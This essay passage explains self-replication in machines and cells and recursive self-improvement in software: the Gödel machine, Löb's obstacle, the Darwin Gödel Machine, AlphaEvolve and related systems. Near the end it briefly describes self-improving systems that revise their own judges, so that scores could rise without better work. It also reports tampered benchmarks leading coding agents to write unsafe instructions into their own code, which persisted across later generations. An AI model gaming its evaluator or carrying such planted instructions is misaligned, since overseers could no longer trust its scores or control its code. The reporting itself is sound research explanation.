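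Novelty did not last in these races either. The warriors' behaviour changed more and more slowly and became more similar across separate races, although their code stayed as varied as before. The slowdown is partly due to the design, since each new opponent makes less difference as the list of opponents grows. The convergence between races surprised the team, who compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. But the convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many races. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The results might differ if all the warriors evolved at once, which Kumar and colleagues suggest trying.

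Language models greatly reduce the problem of brittleness because they can propose changes to code that are likely to make sense. The same method can improve useful software, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. However, success in these experiments would be weaker evidence that evolution can produce intelligence, because much of the intelligence is present from the start in a language model that learned about code from what people had written.

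### From complexity to intelligence

Even a digital world in which complexity kept rising might never produce intelligence, just as bacteria have never evolved brains. The evolution of human minds proves that intelligence can evolve, but not that it is likely to. Standish points out a selection effect, since anyone who wonders about the evolution of intelligence must live on a planet where it happened, however rare such planets are.

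Another obstacle is the amount of computing required. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated how much computing it would take to repeat natural evolution. She assumed that 10²¹ animals with nervous systems are alive at any time, most of them tiny worms, and that an average nervous system does the equivalent of 10⁴ operations a second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three million billion years.

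Evolving intelligence digitally could take much less computation than estimated, because experimenters could select directly for intelligence, which natural evolution did not do. They could also shorten the generations and begin with artificial neural networks instead of waiting for neurons to evolve. But it could take much more, because the estimate covers only nervous systems, not the bodies and surroundings that made brains useful. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through rare luck, one simulation might not be enough to produce it.

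Shortcuts also tend to leave evolution less to discover. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) describes robot evolution experiments as a kind of animal breeding, since people design the first generation and decide what to select for. In one example, researchers studied how fish came to have backbones by evolving the tails of three swimming robots over ten generations. Winfield notes that such an experiment can model how a backbone improves, but not how one first evolves.

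*More Recent Developments* reports that some researchers still regard open-ended evolution as a promising route to general AI, even beyond the human level. The experiments don't rule this out, and Avida shows that selection can assemble abilities that blind search would almost never find. But no digital world has yet evolved anything close to general intelligence from simple replicators. EQU only compares two strings of bits, and the best Core War programs are good at crashing other programs.

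## Self-replication in matter and how fast it can grow

A program copies itself into memory that people have already built and powered, but a machine that copies itself in matter has to find parts or raw materials and the energy to work on them. It can multiply only as fast as the scarcest of these allows. Every physical replicator that engineers have built receives some essential part of each copy ready-made.

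### Doubling and closure

If every replicator makes one copy of itself in a time *T*, and the old ones keep working, the number doubles every *T*:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Here *N*₀ is the number at the start and *N*(*t*) is the number after time *t*. A machine that takes a year to copy itself has about a thousand descendants after ten years and a million after twenty. Starting with twice as many machines saves only one year, whereas halving the copying time *T* halves the time needed to reach any given number.

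The formula holds only while every copy has what it needs. A self-copying machine's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply itself. Engineers usually consider matter, energy and control separately, and closure is hardest to achieve for control. Production capacity also matters. If a factory can make all its own parts but produces only half the motors for a copy each year, the copy will take two years.

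### NASA's lunar factory

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", seaside factories that would copy themselves out of air, water and soil until people harvested them for materials. A team convened by NASA worked out a more detailed design over ten weeks at Santa Clara University in the summer of 1980. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon and build a copy of itself within a year.

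Paving machines would focus sunlight with large mirrors to melt the lunar soil into a hard floor. Robotic loaders would dig up more soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials using hydrofluoric acid. Another robot would cast molten rock and metal in plaster moulds. Mobile robots would then assemble the parts under a canopy of solar cells that powered the site.

With full closure, one seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years, with a total mass of about 100,000 tonnes. But the team estimated that 4 to 10 per cent of each factory's mass might still have to come from Earth. These "vitamin" parts, such as microchips and precision instruments, would be light but hard to make.

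If the share is 4 per cent, each new factory needs 4 tonnes of imports. If rockets can deliver 100 tonnes a year, they can supply 25 new factories a year, so growth is exponential for five years and then linear.

| Years | Factories with no imports | Factories with 4% imports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 157 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 407 |

If rockets deliver *S* tonnes a year, a factory weighs *M* tonnes and the imported share is *f*, the limit is *S*/(*f* × *M*) new factories a year. When *S* equals *M*, raising closure (the share not imported) from 96 to 99 per cent raises the limit from 25 to 100, but growth is still linear once it reaches the limit. Growth would stay exponential only if the factories needed no imports or the shipments kept doubling too.

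A local shortage can limit growth in the same way as a dependence on imports. Extracting aluminium from lunar soil takes chlorine, which is very rare on the Moon, so a lack of chlorine could slow growth even if the factory made all its own parts.

Nobody has built such a factory. In 2012 Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA proposed starting with crude machines and a lot of imports, then raising closure with each generation of equipment. In their model, the industry became self-sufficient in 20 to 40 years.

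### Printers, cubes and frog cells

RepRap is a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath, and in 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second one. Early models made about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People helped RepRap reproduce, as bees help Butler's plants, by supplying the plastic, buying the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembling the machine. RepRap spread because people wanted printers and its designs were free. Users improved the designs as they copied them, as the owners of Gray's boats did.

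Other engineers have automated the assembly step instead. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built robots out of cubes that swivel along a diagonal and grip each other with magnets. A tower of four cubes could bend over, pick up new cubes and stack them into another tower of four in about two and a half minutes. People placed the new cubes at fixed spots within reach, and each cube already contained a motor and a microprocessor loaded with the program. In *Robot Metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues described bar-shaped modules that crawl, join into larger shapes and absorb more bars. These modules also came with motors and batteries inside. One pyramid-shaped robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster.

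Von Neumann warned that the choice of parts can make self-copying trivial, and for these robots it nearly is. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, reviewed modular robots, RepRap and NASA's plans, and concluded that none of these technologies could reproduce complex functional elements. They added that biological systems, by contrast, reproduce on their own but are difficult to get to do what the experimenter wants.

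Xenobots are small clusters of cells from embryos of the African clawed frog that swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that xenobots in a dish of loose frog stem cells pushed the cells into piles. Piles of at least about fifty cells stuck together, grew hairs of their own within five days and began to swim. Given more loose cells, these offspring could make piles too. Round xenobots produced two generations at most. The team then used simulated evolution on a computer to search for better shapes and found a C shape, which gathers bigger piles. Starting with C-shaped parents extended the process to four generations.

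In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, Kriegman calls the xenobot a self-replicating robot but adds that making one essentially meant sculpting the right material into the right shape. Most of the abilities it needs come from the cells themselves. Each loose cell is already alive, with a full frog genome, its own store of energy, and a tendency to stick to its neighbours and grow hairs. The experimenters also provide fresh cells for every generation. Because piles of cells round themselves off into balls, the offspring do not inherit the C shape. Xenobots copy themselves in the sense that they produce more swimmers, but there is no design that selection could improve from one generation to the next.

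### Cells from nonliving parts

Biologists who want to build a cell have started from both ends, by stripping down living cells and by putting molecules together.

The J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States took the first approach. In 2010 its researchers chemically made the genome of one bacterium, copying about a million letters of DNA from the natural version, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell lived and multiplied with the new genome. By 2016 they had cut the genome down to 473 genes. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues found that this reduced the bacterium's fitness by more than half, but that it recovered the loss over 2,000 generations of evolution. So a cell with a synthetic genome can grow, divide and evolve, but it inherits everything else from a natural cell, including its membrane and its protein-building ribosomes.

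In March 2026 the institute killed the receiving cells before transplanting new genomes into them. Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026, *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*) used a drug that ties the two strands of DNA together so the cell can't copy its genome. The treatment cut the number of surviving cells about a millionfold, yet successful transplants fell only from about 68 per experiment to about 25. The team concluded that the new genomes were reviving dead cells, and called the result the first living synthetic bacterial cell made from nonliving parts.

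"Dead" here means unable to replicate. The machinery that reads genes was still intact. No transplants grew at high doses of the drug, which probably damage that machinery. In von Neumann's terms, the researchers replaced the description and kept the constructor.

Building a cell from the bottom up means supplying the constructor as well. In *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026) filled fatty bubbles with a commercial kit for making proteins and a genome of six genes, two for copying the DNA and four for making a membrane fat. About 8 per cent of more than 34,000 bubbles did both at once. The new fat was only about 0.7 per cent of the total, too little for the bubbles to grow visibly.

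SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026, grows and divides. It is a fatty bubble containing 90,000 letters of DNA in seven separate rings and 36 enzymes that read it. One of its proteins sits in the membrane and attracts smaller bubbles full of supplies, which merge with the cell and enlarge it. Other proteins later crowd onto the membrane until it bends and splits in two. According to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive*, earlier groups had made bubbles that divide and bubbles that copy DNA, but nobody had put growth and division under the control of the cell's own DNA.

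The supply bubbles contain sugar, fats, enzymes and ribosomes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Ribosomes are the largest gap in SpudCell's closure. Each has more than 50 proteins, and in a growing bacterium about a third of all ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. SpudCell has no genes for them. Its genome is smaller than the 113,000 letters biologists once suggested as a minimum for a living cell, but it also lacks genes for some of a cell's hardest tasks. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) proposed a chemical system that would copy itself and evolve on small nutrient molecules alone, and SpudCell is still far from that.

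The cells falter after five rounds of division. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports two possible causes. The ribosomes may wear out or spread too thinly, since five divisions leave each descendant with one thirty-second of the original stock, apart from what feeding replaces. The other possible cause is that the cell has no internal scaffolding to share out its seven rings of DNA, and only about 30 per cent of the cells have a complete set after five rounds.

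Small losses at each division are enough to produce this result. If the loss rate is the same in every round, about 79 per cent of cells with a full set pass it on intact at each division. If the seven rings are also lost independently, each one reaches a daughter cell about 96.6 per cent of the time. A failure rate of about one in thirty for each ring therefore leaves most of the population defective after five generations.

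SpudCell, a cell built from nonliving molecules, can now grow and divide for a few generations if people keep feeding it, but it does not yet evolve by itself. The team altered one variant to make more of the protein that attracts supplies, and within five generations it had outcompeted the original. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) adds that the variant's advantage was greater when food was scarce. This demonstrates heredity and selection, but the researchers introduced the variation themselves. As Adamala explained in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, the enzyme that copies the DNA is too accurate to produce useful mutations. She wants one that makes more errors, but not so many that they ruin the genome. She also says that SpudCells are not alive.

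### Klainerman's comparison

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman uses the unfinished synthesis of life as an argument against the singularity. He points out that biologists have tried for seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. They know it is possible, since life exists, and they have made many of the components, but they cannot get the components to sustain one another. He argues that building a machine that keeps improving itself would be more ambitious, because nothing like it is known to exist. The two projects are alike in that both require autonomy. A living thing keeps itself and its evolution going with only materials and energy from outside, and a self-improving AI would have to do the same with only computing resources, power and data.

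He draws on two critics of research into life's origin. The chemist James Tour says researchers could not assemble a working cell even if they were given every molecule and DNA sequence they asked for. The biochemist Anthony Futerman describes a reaction for making membrane fats that worked by itself but yielded much less when another compound was present.

Klainerman also writes that the synthesis of life seems further off now than before. That is hard to reconcile with SpudCell, which appeared three months before his essay but is missing from its list of advances. Researchers built SpudCell from molecules they could fully specify, much as in Tour's thought experiment, and it copies its DNA, grows and divides. They started from enzymes and ribosomes that evolution had already refined, which is much easier than starting from simple chemicals, but engineers who want a working cell have no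 reason to give up that advantage.

They also have no reason to copy nature. Natural cells divide with the help of an internal skeleton, and for years that step blocked attempts to build a dividing cell. Adamala's team used crowded proteins instead. Similarly, a self-improving AI need not repeat whatever made organisms self-sustaining, so slow progress in biology is weak evidence of how long the engineering will take. The hardest part of building a cell is making the machinery that reads the instructions. Software gets that machinery from the computer it runs on, which Klainerman's own definition of autonomy allows.

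Futerman's point that parts must sustain one another does not depend on the history of biology. The six-gene cell is a mild example. DNA copying works best at about 30 °C, while making proteins and fats works best at 37 °C, so the team settled on 34 °C. Neither process noticeably hindered the other at that temperature, which shows that combining parts does not always go as badly as in Futerman's example. The problem is worse in SpudCell, where small losses in each part add up until the cycle fails. A system that improves itself would likewise have to keep every stage going, from finding ideas to testing them and catching its own mistakes, because excellent performance at one stage cannot make up for another that keeps failing.

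However, a system can speed up long before it is autonomous. Self-improving AI depends on human researchers as the lunar factory depends on vitamin parts. If every round of improvement takes the same amount of human work, the supply of researchers will eventually limit the pace, but if each round takes less than the last, progress can keep accelerating even if closure is never complete. Klainerman gives good reasons to doubt that AI research has reached full closure, but an acceleration large enough to matter may not require it.

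### Robots that build robots

The world economy comes much closer to full closure than any single device. It makes its own machines, mines its own materials and trains its own engineers, and is the best example of Butler's idea that a whole industry can be the replicator. At 3 per cent annual growth, it doubles about every 23 years. Its need for people, who take around twenty years to grow up, is one reason it doesn't grow faster.

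Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, consider what would happen if machines replaced people in this loop. They describe three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots take over the manual work as well, and robots and factories build more robots and factories. With existing physical technology, the stock might double about once a year.
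3. Technology improves until machines can build on a molecular scale, and doubling times fall to weeks or even days.

They expect the industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower. Mental work is easier to automate than manual work, and improved software can go into use without a new factory. The underlying technologies also advance at different speeds. By their estimates, computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, while the efficiency of robots takes perhaps one to four years to double.

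In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, checks the one-year figure against data on American industry. He starts with the government's input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other, and calculates how fast the whole stock of equipment could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work.

A made-up economy with only robots and power stations shows the principle. Suppose that making one robot a year ties up half a robot and half a power station, and that making one power station a year ties up one of each. Making one of each a year then ties up 1.5 robots and 1.5 stations, so an economy with 100 robots and 100 stations can make about 67 of each in a year. If new equipment goes to work as soon as it is ready, both stocks double roughly every twelve and a half months. With 100 robots but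 only 50 stations, the economy would have to spend about eight months building only stations before balanced growth could begin.

For the real economy, Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year. Today's economy is unbalanced, much like the one with too few power stations. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* notes that the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal for the fastest growth, so it could not switch to that growth rate at once. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, which allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for production methods from any period since 1947.

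These figures describe what production methods would allow, and they assume robots that can do every kind of physical work, which nobody has in 2026. Several bottlenecks could also remain.

Energy sets the tightest limit on growth, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*. The limit depends on payback time, which is how long an industry's equipment, including everything its suppliers use, takes to produce enough to replace itself. If power stations had a payback time of one year, no economy that relied on them could keep doubling faster than about every eight months.

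Microchips may be another, as they were for the lunar factory. A reader of Binder's first part suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year with current technology could be difficult, but doubted that this would prevent fairly rapid growth. Construction time makes it harder. If a chip plant takes three years to build and capacity has to double every year, the plants under construction at any moment must total seven times the running capacity. That is possible in principle, but the industry would have to finance seven plants under construction for every one earning income.

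Whether raw materials would limit growth is more disputed. Binder argued in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that scarcity is not a hard barrier. He also thinks restraint would be unstable, because countries that chose slower growth would fall behind the others.

Even without a shortage of materials, the doubling could not go on for long on Earth. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the planet absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match that sunlight after twelve to thirteen doublings. Waste heat would become a serious problem well before then. At one doubling a year, an industrial explosion would therefore have to slow down within about a decade or move into space, though by then the economy could be a thousand times its present size.

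The idea of the third stage's molecular machines goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he described a tiny replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, it would have multiplied to 68 billion, and in less than two days, if nothing ran out, the replicators would outweigh the Earth. Drexler warned that such replicators might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became famous as "gray goo". But the assumption that nothing runs out is very important. Bacteria can double almost as fast, but they run short of food and other organisms eat them, so they have not consumed the Earth.

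Drexler later regretted the phrase. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need replicators that can live in the wild. Fixed machines in a factory, supplied with fuel and instructions from outside, could do the same work more efficiently. They could not escape and multiply, because they would lack the necessary closure. Phoenix and Drexler still thought someone might build a free-living replicator on purpose, but they considered it unlikely to happen by accident.

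## Software that rewrites itself

A program can rewrite itself without gathering materials or building physical parts, which is one reason most arguments for an intelligence explosion are about software. Software can improve in several ways, but only one is recursive. If a coding assistant corrects a mistake in an answer, it improves that answer but may make the same mistake again. If it adds a search tool to its own code, it improves the program, and later answers benefit too. If it changes how it chooses, makes and tests such additions, it improves the procedure that improves the program, which can make later improvements better.

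Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, call this procedure the improver. In simplified form, they write one round of improvement as

new version = improver(old version, feedback)

Recursion begins when the improver is one of the things that the improver changes.

A program that can rewrite its own code won't necessarily improve much. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The faster version does the same job as the original, so it finds much the same speed-ups in less time.

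### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and need not be very good at it. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, what is known about the environment, how to add up rewards, and the machine's own starting code. (As with quines, including its own code causes no infinite regress.)

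1. The searcher writes a candidate replacement program and tries to prove a theorem about it.
2. It checks whether the proof ends in the statement *u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(don't switch at time *t*), where *u* is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. If so, the new program takes control and may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.
4. If not, the search continues.

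A machine that doesn't switch goes on searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes any better replacement it might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore also proves that waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, given the definition of reward and the axioms, if the axioms are consistent. The proof also covers the change's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need one procedure for improving its improver, another for improving that one, and so on.

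In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a very general method that needs a long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever always earns a reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

Useful proofs are seldom short. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that needs proof before it rewrites itself has to pass over some good rewrites. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either, but engineers routinely adopt unproved changes because those changes work in trials.

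A more practical difficulty is that the value of a change depends on things nobody can write down as axioms. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a new testing tool that seems certain to help a coding agent may suit one set-up but confuse an agent in another. To prove the benefit in advance, the machine would need a theory of how a large neural network will react to the tool.

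The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 50 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable program would, but in this example the constant is about 10³⁴. The machine could replace its searcher with a better one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof justifying the change.

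### Löb's obstacle

A machine that insists on proof has a further problem when its successor will reason in the same way. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses as a source of trouble for AI agents. Let *T* be a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. The theorem states:

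If *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* proves *X*.

When *X* is the statement 0 = 1, a system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

A machine that acts only when it can prove in the formal theory *T* that an action is safe can't give general permission to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe. To approve the successor in advance, the old machine has to conclude from this that the action is safe, including for actions it has never considered. By Löb's theorem, *T* allows that conclusion only for actions the old machine could prove safe by itself. It would therefore have to check its successor's decisions one at a time instead of handing them over.

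*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that in one formal model this obstacle prevents an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. A careless remedy leads to the opposite error, in which the agent trusts its successors too readily. Each version can then put off an important task because it expects a later version to do it, so the task never gets done.

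Schmidhuber thought some rewrites of the proof searcher would be easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of a subroutine. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine can't establish that without assuming that what the searcher proves is true. So the obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too, in just the cases that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

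One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker formal system, which the stronger one can prove sound, but reasoning power then falls with every generation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of strength. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* replaces certainty with probabilities, though the result was announced with a warning that it did not resolve the obstacle.

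Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reasoning, but the system may still be right and may still build a successor that works well. People can't prove their own reasoning sound either, yet they train students and write software that outperform them.

Proofs are also easier to find when there is less to prove. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes an interpreter that can change its own rules. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but it takes effect only after a small trusted proof checker verifies that everything that already worked will still work. In her demonstration, the checker accepts a rule that lets a number act as a multiplication instruction, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result. The guarantee covers only the old behaviour, so someone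 else must judge whether the new rule is an improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof and tested each change instead. Their Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so the team assumed that getting better at coding would also make an agent better at rewriting itself.

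The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, and the editing tool could only replace a whole file at a time. Each run then repeated the following cycle to create 80 new agents:

1. **Select.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests one improvement.
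3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the suggestion on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
5. **Keep.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

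where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After four working children, its weight falls to 0.1. The rule favours good agents but moves on from them, and no imperfect agent's chance ever reaches zero.

The team used two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 20% to 50% on the tasks used from SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The agents had learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a problem, and use a model to choose the best one.

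The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

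The fourth row shows the test of recursion, in which the unimproved starting agent made all the changes. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting the improved agents do the editing added another 11 points, so most of the gain would have come without recursion. In the full system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did the editing. This fits the idea that better coders make better changes to themselves, but the evidence is thin because the 10-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, though, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

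The archive mattered more than self-editing. Without an archive, one bad edit handicaps every later version. The line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent, much as some of the programs that evolved EQU in Avida depended on a harmful mutation.

Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. The best SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the team switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent using the same model. The best Polyglot agent's improvements carried over much less well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 36.8%, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6%. Some of the changes found in the Polyglot run probably compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini, the model it used.

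The system could not edit the language model, the benchmarks, the archive or the selection rule. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could also rewrite the code that trains the model. They left this out because of the cost.

### AlphaEvolve and the model it runs on

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, evolves programs for problems that people choose. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score each version automatically. Gemini, Google's language model, is shown some of the best earlier versions and proposes edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the edited programs, then stores the promising ones for later prompts. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known general method, from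 1969.

Liu and colleagues class AlphaEvolve as a system that improves outputs, since it writes programs for other purposes and does not change itself. But one of those programs was part of Gemini's training, so a language model helped speed up the training of its successors. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made them 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

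This feedback loop is real but weak. If each round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. The loop also depends on people, who picked the problem, wrote the scoring program and put the result into use. A model that trains faster is not necessarily better at finding the next speed-up, though its makers can use the time they save for more training or experiments.

### Editing the improver

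Later systems can edit more of their own improvement procedure. They also test the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that the best coder is the best parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Their system judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system uses this measure to guide its search, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

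Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit both the agent that performs tasks and the agent that produces new agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems fully open-ended. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, because a system that can edit the program that makes changes may still be unable to edit some of the rules for testing and accepting them. AIDE², also from 2026, rewrites a research agent's search strategy and memory, but the outer program that improves the agent stayed fixed during the main run.

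| System | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for problems that people choose | Model, scoring program, search loop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code and tools | Model, benchmarks, archive, selection rule |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code, including its search strategy | Model, outer improver |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the code that produces new agents | Model, possibly some rules for testing and accepting changes |

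A fixed improver can produce better and better agents, so a rising score in any of these systems does not show that the improver itself has improved. Testing that requires giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing how much each improves the system. Liu and colleagues report two such comparisons.

MetaRSI-v1 can change its model, the software around the model, and the policies that decide how to update both. In one round, the revised improver raised the score by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Over five rounds, the gains totalled 26.2 and 20.7 points. This is the clearest sign so far of improvement that helps to produce more improvement. However, the comparison leaves out the resources used to revise the improver, and the gains shrank from round to round with both versions.

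AIDE² tested a research agent that the system had evolved as the improver, and it did about as well as the original outer improver. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two ended at about 0.780 and 0.782. Becoming better at research in general may not make an agent better at improving research agents.

People are most reluctant to let a system control the test it is judged by. The systems above get feedback mainly from running code, and the results are hard to dispute. Some newer systems also revise their own judges, which they may need to do when a fixed test becomes too easy or no longer fits the work. But if the judge and the agent change together, a rising score might only mean that the judge now gives higher scores for the same work. One such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore checks new judges against known correct answers.

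A bad test can also do lasting damage. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which tampered benchmarks led self-modifying coding agents to write unsafe instructions into their own code. Later generations kept the instructions even after the experimenters restored clean benchmarks, because each version builds on the last.

### The information limit

Another objection is that any program that improves itself without outside help seems unable to learn anything not already implicit in its starting code. A short calculation confirms this in one sense.

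Take a deterministic program that receives no input, and let it run for *t* steps, rewriting itself as much as it likes. Anyone who has the starting code and the number *t* can reproduce the result exactly, by running the code for *t* steps. The shortest description of the result therefore can't be much longer than the starting code plus the number *t*, which takes about log₂ *t* bits to write down. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, *K*,

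*K*(result after *t* steps) ≤ *K*(starting code) + log₂ *t* + a small correction

The correction covers a fixed set of instructions for running the code and a few bits to mark where the step count ends. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 30,000 years to perform 10³⁰ steps. By then the program could have gained about 100 bits of algorithmic information, roughly the amount in 13 letters of text.

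Matthew Mahoney obtained a similar bound by counting versions instead of steps. The first version and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th version, so the gain is at most about log *n*. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-improving program could gain only very little knowledge in practice.

That conclusion holds only if "knowledge" means algorithmic information, a measure that ignores how long it takes to work something out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A complete table of best moves would therefore contain hardly any more algorithmic information than the rules, even though no computer could produce it. A program that learns chess by playing against itself, with fixed settings for its random-number generator, is a closed system of this kind. It can go from random moves to beating every human player while gaining fewer than a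 hundred bits. Anyone with the original code could regenerate its trained network, which may contain millions of numbers.

The same confusion affects a proof that Yampolskiy sketches against deliberate self-improvement. It holds that if a program can't solve a problem, it also can't build a successor that solves it, because building the successor would have been a way of solving the problem. This is correct if the program has unlimited time. But when time is limited, self-improvement can let a system do now what it could otherwise do only eventually. A programmer who needs ten years to write a winning chess program can't beat a grandmaster tomorrow, but the finished program can beat one right away.

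The limit does matter for facts that don't follow from the starting code, such as a stranger's telephone number or the outcome of an experiment with an unknown material. It also matters for goals that require ever more information, such as producing the enormous numbers in Chaitin's model.

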